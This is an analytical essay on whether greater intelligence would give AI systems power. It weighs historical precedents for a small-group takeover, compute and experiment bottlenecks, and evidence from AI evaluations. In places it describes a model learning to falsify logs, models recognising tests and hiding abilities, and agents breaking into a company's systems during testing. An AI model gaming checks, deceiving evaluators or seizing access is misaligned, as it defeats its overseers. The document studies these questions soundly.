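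It is also compatible with the opposite, since no data show that the line stays straight. It could flatten, as it seems to among top earners in Sweden, or steepen, as in Finland. IQ scores also rank people against other people, so it isn't clear what being 20 standard deviations ahead would mean.

The calculation also holds everything except intelligence constant. Every man in the Swedish registers could own property, sign contracts and stand for election, and most spoke the same language as the people whose support they needed. An AI system may have very different access to these things, and a study of people who have them can't measure how far intelligence would make up for lacking them.

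### Societies

Patel's claim that intelligence benefits groups more than individuals draws on the work of Garett Jones, an economist and author of *Hive Mind* (2015). In earlier work with the psychologist Joel Schneider, Jones found that one extra IQ point goes with about 1 percent higher wages for an individual. They calculated that this direct effect on productivity explains only about a sixth of income inequality between countries. Jones attributes much of the rest of the link between national scores and national income to the benefits of having intelligent neighbors, coworkers and voters.

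One of these benefits is cooperation. Jones reviewed decades of experiments in which American students played the prisoner's dilemma, a game where each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. Students cooperated 5 to 8 percentage points more often for each additional 100 points in their school's average score on the SAT, a college admissions test. Another benefit is reliability in making products that a single mistake can ruin. If a computer chip takes 100 steps to make and workers get each step right 99 percent of the time, only 37 percent of the chips will work, compared with 90 percent if they get each step right 99.9 percent of the time. A small improvement in workers' reliability can therefore determine whether a country has a chip industry.

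The national scores are much weaker evidence than the Swedish registers. Many studies use a collection by Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen, who in 2002 had test results for 81 countries and estimated the scores of 104 others from countries they considered comparable. Some of the test results came from small or unrepresentative samples. Lynn and Vanhanen later put the average for sub-Saharan Africa below 70, but Jelte Wicherts and colleagues reviewed the studies systematically in 2010 and put it at about 82. Even that figure is hard to interpret, because a test designed in one culture may not measure the same ability in another. Jones also uses international school tests, which have better samples but depend more directly on school quality.

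Better data would not settle how test scores and national wealth affect each other. Average IQ scores rose by roughly three points a decade in many countries during the 20th century, far too fast for genetic change to be the cause. Schooling, nutrition and health probably explain much of the rise, and rich countries can afford more of all three. National wealth may therefore raise test scores as well as result from them. Institutions alone can also have a very large effect on wealth. When Korea split in 1945, the people on both sides had much the same history and abilities. Income per person is now more than 20 times as high in the South as in the North.

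Strenze suggests that economic growth depends partly on how well a society matches talented people to demanding jobs. If so, two countries with the same average intelligence test score could grow at very different rates. A country that gave its best positions to the rulers' relatives would waste much of its people's ability.

Wealth also differs from power. Singapore is rich and its students are among the best in the world on international tests, but Russia has far more military power. Power between states depends heavily on population, territory and weapons. Jones's mechanisms are more convincing than his country comparisons, because the arithmetic of the chip factory holds wherever workers make fewer mistakes. The mechanisms explain how ability could make a group productive, but whether the group controls anything beyond its own output depends on its size, its resources and its neighbors.

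### Humans and chimpanzees

The comparison between humans and apes is probably the most common argument that intelligence brings power. The forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* gives a simple version of the argument, then starts to question it. In this version, humans are a bit like chimpanzees but substantially smarter, and humans control the future of life on Earth, including that of chimpanzees. Yudkowsky used the analogy against François Chollet, an AI researcher who doubts that an intelligence explosion will happen.

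The great advantage of comparing humans with chimpanzees, rather than individual people with each other, is the size of the gap in intelligence. Human brains have about three times the mass of chimpanzee brains, and luck, charm or family connections have never given chimpanzees power over humans. But this is a single case, and the two species differ in many other ways, including language, hands and how readily they cooperate with strangers.

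The writer David Chapman objects that for hundreds of thousands of years, humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees. Technologies that greatly increased human power began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently through cultural evolution, and the Industrial Revolution almost certainly didn't happen because people had become innately cleverer.

Chapman overstates how weak early humans were. Long before farming, people had fire, spears and sewn clothing and had spread to every continent except Antarctica, while chimpanzees never left Africa. But he is right about recent millennia, when human power grew enormously while innate ability probably changed little.

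Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people learn from each other so well that useful knowledge builds up over generations, until a society knows far more than any of its members could have worked out alone. He calls this cumulative culture. Part of his evidence is an experiment in which Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 two-and-a-half-year-old children. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems involving space, quantity and cause, but were much better at learning a solution by watching someone else. Children that young are still early in their development, so the experiment is weaker evidence of how adults would compare.

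Henrich also describes intelligent adults who died because they lacked the right cultural knowledge. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people lived. Like the Yandruwandha, they ate a fern called nardoo, but they did not prepare it properly, so it remained mildly poisonous and hard to digest. Burke and Wills died, although Wills wrote that he was eating plenty of it. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

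To show how learning from others can matter more than individual brilliance, Henrich imagines two populations:

- **Geniuses** each have a 1 in 10 chance of working out a certain invention during their lives, but have only one friend to learn from.
- **Butterflies** each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of working it out, but have ten friends.

Anyone whose friend has the invention has a 50 percent chance of learning it from that friend. In the long run, about 18 percent of the Geniuses have the invention, compared with 99.9 percent of the Butterflies.

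Defenders of the ape comparison can reply that culture depends on cognitive ability. Chimpanzees have had just as long to accumulate culture as humans have. They have traditions, such as cracking nuts with stones, but these have not grown into anything like human technology. Henrich's account partly supports this reply, because he thinks culture and brains evolved together, as those who were better at learning useful knowledge had an advantage.

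In his model, a tenfold drop in this one cognitive skill would make the invention rare instead of nearly universal. If the Butterflies learned from a friend only one time in 20, each person with the invention would pass it on to half a person on average, so it would keep dying out, and only about 0.2 percent would have it at any time. Intelligence may therefore have given humans power after all, by taking them past the point where knowledge starts to accumulate.

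The same model supports Vinding's view that this step can't happen twice. If the Butterflies learned from their friends every time instead of half the time, the share with the invention would rise only from 99.9 to nearly 100 percent. But the model covers just one invention, and better learners might also master things too difficult for people or share knowledge much faster.

A language model learns from much of what people have written, so it doesn't need hundreds of thousands of years to build up its own culture. The case of Burke and Wills shows the limit of this advantage, since some of the most useful knowledge is in what people do and may never be written down. A model also doesn't inherit the farms, factories and governments that people built with their knowledge, and chimpanzees never faced a rival that was already using them.

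### Small groups that took over empires

Daniel Kokotajlo, the co-author of *AI 2027*, looked for a closer precedent in wars between humans. In a 2020 essay, "Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover", he describes three expeditions:

- **Hernán Cortés** landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. The Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell in 1521.
- **Francisco Pizarro** captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532 with 168 men.
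- **Afonso de Albuquerque** took the ports of Hormuz, Goa and Malacca for Portugal between 1507 and 1515, which gave it a large share of control over trade in the Indian Ocean.

Kokotajlo points out that the invaders had a tiny share of the world's resources, knew little about the places they attacked, and fought among themselves. Their technology and strategic cunning were better than their opponents', but not enormously so. He infers that a small AI takeover is less implausible than people sometimes think, but notes that he is not a historian and that a few cases prove nothing about AI.

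The most familiar objection is that disease made the conquests possible. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in 1520 and killed many of its people, including the emperor Cuitláhuac, before the final siege. An epidemic, possibly also smallpox, probably killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac a few years before Pizarro arrived, and his sons then fought a civil war over the succession. After readers pressed this point, Kokotajlo added that his lesson may apply only in times of chaos and disruption. Albuquerque's conquests are his best answer, because people around the Indian Ocean had long been exposed to the same diseases as Europeans. But Albuquerque seized ports rather than empires, received ships from Portugal, and failed to take Aden in 1513.

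The role of local allies is a more serious objection to the claim that a few hundred men defeated an empire. The historian Matthew Restall has stressed how much of the fighting other Indigenous peoples did. The Aztecs drove Cortés out of Tenochtitlan in 1520 with heavy losses. When he besieged the city the next year, he had fewer than 1,000 Spaniards and tens of thousands of allies, many from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs. The Tlaxcalans had their own reasons to fight and could reasonably think they were using the Spaniards.

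This objection makes the precedent less impressive militarily but more relevant to AI. Like the Spanish, an AI system would start with few resources of its own. People might strengthen it to beat their rivals, just as the Tlaxcalans could help bring about Spanish rule without wanting it.

Pizarro's success shows that an outsider can also gain power by using someone else's authority. Atahualpa kept giving orders from captivity, and his subjects obeyed them, even filling a room with gold for his ransom. For several months the Spaniards could use a system of command they could not have built themselves. They could do this only because millions of people still accepted Atahualpa's right to rule.

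Kokotajlo chose three successes, but many other expeditions failed. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in Mexico, led about 300 men into Florida. Only four of them are known to have reached Mexico alive. The famous conquests also took longer to complete than their dates suggest, since an independent Inca state held out until 1572 and the last Maya kingdom until 1697.

The conquerors had steel, horses and ships, which came from the accumulated culture of Europe and Asia, and experience of similar wars. Their victories are not evidence that they were more intelligent than the people they defeated. The cases support the claim that a small group can turn a limited advantage into a great deal of power when its opponents are divided or sick. They don't show that greater cognitive ability would produce such an advantage, or that it would be enough against opponents who were united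 and knew what was coming.

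## How far thinking can replace resources, experiments and time

Cortés made up for a shortage of soldiers by recruiting Tlaxcalans. An AI system short of money, laboratories or time might also find allies, but many takeover arguments also include the assumption that better thinking could make up for much of the shortage.

Economists would ask whether thinking and the other inputs are substitutes or complements. Two inputs are substitutes if more of one makes up for less of the other, and complements if neither is much use alone, like left and right shoes. The careful purchasing agent substituted thinking for money by reading suppliers' delivery records, which cut the number of trial orders needed from 1,024 to five, but no amount of reading could have replaced the steel.

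### An illustration with two inputs

Suppose output depends on cognition (C) and everything else (E), which includes equipment, materials, experiments and waiting time. The two inputs have equal weight and both start at 1, so output also starts at 1. Economists often combine inputs with this formula:

**output = (½ × C^ρ + ½ × E^ρ)^(1/ρ)**

The number ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. The table shows what happens if cognition rises and everything else stays at 1. The figures are illustrative, not estimates for any real industry.

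| How the inputs combine | ρ | Output with 1,000 times the cognition | Output with 1,000,000 times the cognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes (ordinary average) | 1 | About 500 | About 500,000 |
| Geometric mean, √(C × E) | 0 (as a limit) | About 32 | 1,000 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | Just under 2 | Just under 2 |

People who expect a superintelligent system to remake the world in weeks tend to assume something like the top row, while people who expect long delays assume something like the bottom row. Both could be right about different domains, since proving a theorem takes little besides thought, but testing a drug requires patients. They disagree largely about which row best describes each domain, and they could agree on how intelligent the system will be without resolving that disagreement.

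The rows also differ in who has bargaining power. Once cognition has risen a thousandfold, doubling every other input adds almost nothing to output if the inputs are perfect substitutes, but in the bottom row it raises output from about 2 to about 4. In that case, the owners of laboratories and mines could charge a very intelligent system a lot to use them, and the system would have more reason to try to take them.

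### What nobody can predict

Some predictions can't be made, however well the predictor thinks. In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start grow exponentially, so a small measurement error soon makes a forecast useless. Jeffrey Heninger works through a simple case in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (2023), an article for the research group AI Impacts.

He reduces the game to a ball bouncing without friction between three disks. Each disk has a radius of 2 cm, and the gaps between them are 5 cm. The player wants to keep the ball between the disks for as long as possible.

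- Imagine two possible paths for the ball, parallel and a tiny distance d apart. They strike the curved edge of a disk at slightly different points.
- Seen from the center of the disk, the angle between those points is at least d ÷ 2 (in radians, with d in centimeters). Bouncing doubles it, so the paths leave at an angle of at least d to each other.
- After the ball has traveled 5 cm to the next disk, the paths are at least 5d apart.

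Each bounce therefore multiplies the uncertainty by at least five. An uncertainty that starts at the width of an atom grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. This is more than the radius of a disk, so the ball could hit the middle of a disk or miss it completely. The player cannot solve this by placing the ball more precisely, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle implies that its velocity would then be less certain. Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict the game more than 12 bounces ahead.

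Better equipment helps little. A player who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimeter can no longer predict its path after four bounces. Making the placement a million times more precise, to within the width of an atom, adds only eight more bounces.

Weather is chaotic, and detailed forecasts become less accurate than historical averages after about ten days. If some human behavior is equally unpredictable, even a superintelligent system might be unable to control a person precisely for long. But it might not need precise control, just as a swindler can take someone's savings without being able to predict the victim's everyday behavior.

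The usual objection is that a system could far surpass people without being omniscient. One reader of Heninger's work on chaos imagined an AI that could do whatever ten trillion clever, conscientious people working together at 100 times human speed could do. It couldn't forecast next month's weather either, but it would be far more capable than humanity.

Heninger's own account of expert pinball supports the objection. Professionals catch the ball with the flippers and aim for ramps that score well and return it. This keeps the ball out of the chaotic part of the table, so they can win without having to predict its path there. People similarly build roofs instead of forecasting every storm, and an AI system could choose plans that work however unpredictable events turn out.

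A player who can keep nudging a chaotic system can sometimes control it with very little force. But this takes continual access, because small errors start growing again as soon as the player loses access.

### Strategy in a noisy world

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman apply a similar idea to companies and countries. They accept that AI may come to far outperform today's humans in many fields, but doubt that it would have much of an edge in long-range strategy.

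Barak and Edelman expect AI to be much more useful as an engineer than as a chief executive, because an engineer's work can be judged sooner. A bridge design can be evaluated before anyone builds the bridge, but a company's ten-year strategy can be judged only over the ten years. As the horizon lengthens, sophisticated forecasts also lose their advantage, until they do no better than a rule of thumb.

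Barak and Edelman compare two companies. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other consists entirely of AI. Because both have excellent engineers, the second company has a large advantage only if its chief executive plans much better than a human with AI advice. The AI might do so by playing what they call "three-dimensional chess", following a plan so intricate that its only justification is an enormous tree of moves and countermoves. They think accidents would spoil most such plans in a noisy world. An adviser's suggestion to sell a product at a loss to gain market share is much simpler, and a human can check the reasoning.

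They add that long-range planning is hard to train. Suppose a system gets its reward only at the end of a task, and every step has a 10 percent chance of leading to a dead end. It will finish a 10-step task about 35 percent of the time, but a 100-step task only about once in 40,000 attempts, so it will have almost no successes to learn from. This argument is weaker than it was in 2022, because developers now use rewards to train models on long programming tasks. But developers can break a program into parts and test each one, which is harder to do with a ten-year strategy.

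Barak and Edelman also use the Swedish military scores. Chief executives of large companies scored lower than doctors but earned about three times as much. Like the other Swedish data, this comparison covers only the human range, so it is weak evidence about AI. Chief executives also need experience, and boards may not choose the best candidates.

Readers made other objections:

- An AI system would need only one intricate plan that worked, so it isn't enough to show that most would fail. This is a fair reply to the essay's title, but a system that tried several failing plans first would probably alert its opponents.
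- The division between occupations is doubtful. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof, while many chief executives worry mostly about the next quarter.
- A system trained for short tasks might acquire long-term goals anyway.

The last objection is the most serious because it doesn't require an AI to be a better strategist than people. Suppose a company rewards a programming model for how well its software seems to run in the first hour. The model might learn to falsify the logs. If the company discovers this months later and trains the model against it, the model may learn to be honest, or it may learn to falsify logs only in ways that nobody will discover months later. In the second case, training has given it a goal about the distant future, although the company only wanted working software. It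 could then use superhuman skill at short tasks to carry out a fairly ordinary long-term plan.

Short-term skill can also add up to a long-term advantage. If a pump company gains 1 percent on an equal-sized rival every week, it will be 68 percent ahead after a year and about 13 times as large after five years, without ever making a five-year forecast. Barak and Edelman could answer that people with short-term AI would gain in the same way, which is right as long as the systems people rely on keep working for them.

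### Learning from little evidence

Yudkowsky's 2008 story *That Alien Message* presents the opposite case, that a strong enough reasoner needs far less evidence than people expect. In the story, stars begin to brighten and dim in a pattern that sends Earth one bit per second for about a month and a half. The message is a picture from another universe, and more pictures follow every ten years. Humanity, with an average IQ of 140, works out much of that universe's physics in the years between pictures.

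The senders turn out to be slow-witted aliens simulating our universe on a computer. Humans persuade them to provide internet access, break into their servers and trick one of them into mixing the contents of some vials, which produces tiny machines. This takes half a billion years for the humans but only three days for the aliens. The aliens represent us facing a fast AI.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using his evidence efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple. In information theory, each bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities. Even within that limit, 20 ideal bits could pick one hypothesis out of a million, and a single photograph contains millions of bits.

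titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, replied that most of those bits tell the viewer nothing about gravity. The first few frames would reveal a great deal, perhaps including that objects exist in three dimensions and accelerate as they fall. But frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the first 2,000. Two falling apples even seem to count against Newton's theory that masses attract each other, since they fall side by side and don't visibly move together. At half a meter apart, their pull on each other is less than 3 trillionths of a newton, while a gentle breeze pushes several billion times as hard. To measure such a force, Henry Cavendish needed a delicate balance, heavy lead balls and an enclosure to keep out the wind.

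titotal then admitted that the pictures of an apple and grass in the post were computer-generated. No program had used either Newton's or Einstein's theory of gravity to make them, so nobody could have deduced either theory from them.

The two are partly arguing about different claims. Yudkowsky wrote that the system would have general relativity as one hypothesis under consideration, perhaps not the leading one, whereas titotal mostly disputes that it would have good reason to believe the theory. Having good reason to believe it matters more for power, because a system can't build much on a theory that is one of thousands it hasn't ruled out. But real AI systems start from centuries of published measurements rather than three frames of video, and titotal grants that an AI could derive the laws of physics from the same information much faster than people did. Even the humans in Yudkowsky's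 story learn from the aliens' physics papers and use their laboratories.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a more practical case in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of their book's online supplement. They first concede that a civilization that thought a thousand times faster would still have to wait for some experiments. They compare this to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip to an hour and 12 minutes, but even instant travel would leave an hour in the shop.

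But they argue that better thinking can shorten the wait. A system might find the answer in old data, invent a faster test, or build a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is right. It might also replace one slow, reliable test with many quick, unreliable ones. If each quick test is right 70 percent of the time, the majority result from about 30 tests will be right roughly 99 percent of the time. This holds only if the tests' errors are independent. Thirty experiments on mice, for example, won't reveal a side effect that occurs only in humans. Running 30 tests at once also takes more equipment.

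Einstein's work on gravity is a good example of thinking replacing an experiment. In 1911 he predicted that the sun would bend starlight by half the correct amount. He corrected the figure in 1915 while completing general relativity, four years before astronomers measured the bending during an eclipse. The theory also explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that waiting for the eclipse held up no real progress. Einstein's early correction supports them, but he could check his theory against Mercury's orbit only because astronomers had spent so long measuring it.

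The Human Genome Project is a less impressive example of thinking replacing time and money. It finished two years early and $300 million under its $3 billion budget, and scientists used better methods to map most of the genome in the last two years. Intelligent people found ways around bottlenecks, but the project still took 13 years and $2.7 billion.

Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that people already plan more and experiment less when failures take longer or are harder to fix. Programmers try things constantly because a failed attempt wastes only seconds, while engineers plan a space probe for years because they can't easily fix it after launch. Fast thinking should therefore help soonest in software. A system that looks for security flaws can test thousands of ideas on its own copy of a program, although it may get only one try at a target that someone is watching.

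### Computing power as a bottleneck

AI research is also software work, but its experiments can take enormous amounts of computing power. The self-improvement argument therefore depends partly on how far thinking can replace that computing.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies the formula from the illustration to progress in AI software. The inputs are AI researchers' thinking and computing power, and the output is the speed of progress. If ρ is below zero, extra thinking can raise that speed only up to a maximum. Economists' estimates of ρ for other industries range from −1.2 to −0.15, which implies a maximum between about 2 and 100 times today's speed. An estimate of −0.4, from American manufacturing, implies a maximum of about 6 times today's speed.

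Forethought thinks these estimates make the bottleneck look too severe for AI research. Economists typically saw the ratio of labor to capital change by about a factor of two, while AI could increase the supply of thinking many thousandfold. They also measured the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. More efficient algorithms also let a lab run more experiments on the same computers, and a washing machine factory has no close equivalent to this.

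Its own best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0. At −0.2, a thousandfold increase in thinking would make progress about 10 times as fast, and no amount of thinking could make it more than 32 times as fast. A shortage of computing power would then slow an intelligence explosion only after AI had already improved a great deal. Forethought tentatively gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that better software alone could achieve, within a year, what would otherwise take 100,000 times as much training computation.

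Direct evidence is scarce. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) offers a first estimate of how far researchers' work can replace computing power in leading AI research, but its two models give opposite answers. In the baseline model, researchers' work and computing power are strong substitutes. In the other, which allows for the growing size of frontier experiments, they are such strong complements that extra thinking achieves almost nothing without extra computing power.

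The crux is whether small experiments show what will work in a full-sized model. Forethought argues that they usually do. The largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of computing power, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than ten years ago, yet progress in algorithms hasn't slowed. This is good evidence against the view that a shortage of large experiments severely limits progress, though researchers also became more numerous and skilled over that period, and a radically new method might behave differently at full size.

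Many researchers take the bottleneck seriously. Computing power came up as a limiting factor in 11 of the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and data in five. Some interviewees saw limited computing power as an engineering problem that more hardware could solve, and others saw it as a possible physical barrier to explosive growth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds human labor as a bottleneck, since relying on people would slow the work if AI could do only some parts of research. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that more capable systems may need fewer experiments, because they may form better hypotheses and search more efficiently.

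### Physical experiments and patients

*When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) considers a world in which AI is better, faster and cheaper than people at nearly every scientific task that takes only a computer. It argues that science would then be limited by the need to choose what to pursue, get physical evidence, check results, earn trust, and have institutions with the authority to decide. Some fields can be studied entirely on a computer and largely avoid the need for physical evidence. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that in other fields, even a superintelligent system would have to wait for experiments to run, and most of its hypotheses would be wrong.

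A system could try to avoid the wait by using old data or simulations. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends using existing data to discard bad ideas cheaply, but argues that this data can't replace controlled experiments and that simulations are often crude. Medicine is especially difficult because trials need volunteers, who may live far from a research site or distrust the people running it. A better drug candidate makes a trial more likely to succeed, but it doesn't shorten the years of follow-up.

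These delays give less protection against a system that intends harm. Drug developers spend much of their time showing that a new drug is safe, which an attacker would have no reason to do. But an attacker would still need to know whether a weapon worked, and testing it in the real world could reveal the plan.

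## What tests and deployments show about AI systems

AI systems now provide evidence about how thinking, performance and control are related. In 2025 and 2026, AI models helped prove a famous theorem, advised beginners in a biology laboratory, tried to invent a training method and ran shops with real money. Some results make AI look close to controlling a great deal, while others make it look almost harmless. To use either as evidence, we need to know when a good or bad performance shows what a system can do.

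### Performance and capability

Harding and Sharadin tie capability to reliable success when a system "tries". To explain why, they imagine testing whether a man called Kevin can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. He might get one vase right by luck, or get one wrong in a badly lit room despite having the skill. Even a perfect score can mislead, because he might have memorized the labels of the test vases, or might be judging by wear in a test where the forgeries happen to be the most worn.

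Here, a model is "trying" to add if adding is the best explanation for its output, whether or not it has intentions. Testers can check this by changing the question. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 whatever the question is, then asks for 23 plus 34. The model correctly answers 57, but it would give the same answer for 24 plus 34, so it isn't adding.

A high test score doesn't always show that an AI system has the ability being tested. GPT-4 did well on a standard set of questions about cause and effect, but researchers found that it had memorized most of the set. BERT, an older language model, seemed to recognize when one sentence follows from another, but it was largely using shortcuts, such as checking whether the sentences shared many words. It did worse on examples where the shortcuts gave the wrong answer.

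Harding and Sharadin hold that a model has a capability if, under at least one set of conditions, such as a particular wording of the request, it reliably succeeds when it tries. This makes capabilities much easier to prove than to rule out. A few hundred genuine successes under one setup are enough to establish a capability, but after a few hundred failures the model might still succeed under a different setup.

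The account also explains why training a model to refuse harmful requests may not make it less capable. Such training mostly changes how often the model tries to carry them out. Similarly, if a company adds a filter that blocks every harmful answer before it reaches customers, the product lacks the harmful capability but the model still has it. Anyone who stole the model without the filter could use that capability.

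### Prompts, tools and budgets

A model's test score can depend heavily on the test's setup. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public part of a reasoning test called ARC. The official setup threw away the model's private reasoning after every action and eventually removed its older actions too. When testers kept the reasoning and compressed the older material, the same model scored 38.3 percent and produced a sixth as much text.

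The first score is like that of a student whose notes someone keeps erasing, so the second is better evidence of what the model can do. But a company that deployed the model with the official setup should expect performance closer to the first score.

Test results also depend on the computing budget. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) separates problems that a model solves reliably within a fixed computing budget from those it solves only by a lucky guess. A model that solves a problem in 2 percent of attempts has an 87 percent chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts. If a computer can check each answer, as it can with some mathematical proofs, repeated guessing is nearly as useful as skill. Without a way to check, nobody can tell the right answer from the wrong ones.

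A model's power also depends on the consequences of failure. A model that breaks into a copy of a bank's software in 2 percent of attempts can keep trying on its own machine, but on the real bank's systems, the first few failures may alert the security team. Two models with the same test score can therefore pose very different threats, depending on whether they can practice in private.

### From capability thresholds to risk

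AI companies' safety frameworks rely heavily on capability thresholds. A company promises to strengthen its safeguards or examine the risk more closely if a model can do something dangerous, such as help people make biological weapons. Thresholds are a sensible starting point because a company can test a model before releasing it. But they measure risk only indirectly, and a model can be more or less risky than its capabilities suggest.

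The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in effect since July 2026 has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic will treat the threshold as met if its models' capabilities are improving, or about to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and if the speedup plausibly comes from AI rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

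METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was accelerating AI research and development at Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

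Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. She added that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, although a shortage of computing power might prevent that.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had crossed an early warning threshold, but agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. These judgments are compatible because faster research could produce a dangerous system or leave too little time for safety work, but its speed doesn't show that either has happened.

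A capable system would also need an inclination to act against people's wishes, access to something that matters, and an opportunity to use that access before anyone stops it to cause a loss of control. For example, a purchasing model with a company's bank login has access, and it also has an opportunity if nobody checks the payments until the end of the month.

More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues), the latest international review of the evidence. According to a summary by IISD, a sustainable development institute, the review recommends combining capability tests with threat modeling, which works out how harm could come about, and with reports of actual incidents. Threat modeling can cover access, and incident reports can show what systems do when they have an opportunity. The German news site heise online reports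 that the experts consider autonomous systems especially risky because it is harder for people to intervene before damage spreads.

Inclination is probably the hardest condition to test. Fattahi (2026), summarizing the same review in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, notes that models are learning to tell safety tests from real use. A model that recognizes a test might behave well only because it is being tested, or might hide an ability. Testing can also create an opportunity, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

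*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists evaluating systems, assessing their effects on society and assessing loss-of-control risk as separate research tasks. Treating them separately is a better guide than a single capability threshold, because a company can lower or raise the risk from a model, however capable it is, by limiting or expanding its access.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

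On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers was the most famous open problem in mathematics. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines long. Alpöge released it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs the next day.

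The proof is extraordinary evidence of cognitive ability, though not of Claude's alone. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search, starting from a simpler setting, and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

The proof itself gave Claude no control over resources. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution, but a language model cannot legally own money, and the institute decides whether to pay the prize and to whom. The prize is also small by the AI industry's standards. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of the research group's findings, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1 million every 13 minutes.

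Anthropic and Alpöge gained much more than Claude did. Alpöge gained a place in the history of mathematics, and Anthropic got a very good advertisement for its product. In *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*, Romero (2026) calls Anthropic's stock market listing the biggest in history. Investors expect customers to pay for the kind of reasoning that helped find the theorem, and did not invest for the sake of that one result. The company and its owners hold the money and decide how to spend it.

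The proof didn't give Claude much authority, even within mathematics. Romero reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers was more than 250,000 pages long, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop." Mathematicians accept the theorem because they trust the programs that checked it. If they had accepted it because Claude said it was true, Claude would have gained a kind of epistemic power.

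Such a system might still be able to gain power. Claude wasn't trying to acquire anything when it helped with a proof, and the same reasoning ability might be useful for hacking or AI research. But the case shows that a great advance in cognitive ability does not automatically bring a comparable increase in the system's own power.

### Beginners in a biology laboratory

The Riemann proof involved an expert using an AI model, whereas Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied beginners in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Language models had already outperformed experts on some written biology tests, which raised the concern that the models could help untrained people make dangerous viruses.

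The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best language models of mid-2025. The other 76 could use the internet but no language models. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked in a laboratory on tasks that mimic the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The models ran without the safety filters that normally block dangerous requests.

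Four people with AI (5.2 percent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6 percent), a difference that isn't statistically significant. People with AI succeeded more often at growing cells (69 percent compared with 55 percent), but that difference fell just short of significance. They also reached more of the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

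The models may have helped somewhat, but the trial was too small to be sure. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have had about a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group to finish, so they overestimated both how well beginners would do and how much AI would help them.

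A model's capability differs from what a person can do with it. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. Participants who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Watching someone handle a pipette may teach a beginner more than a correct written description.

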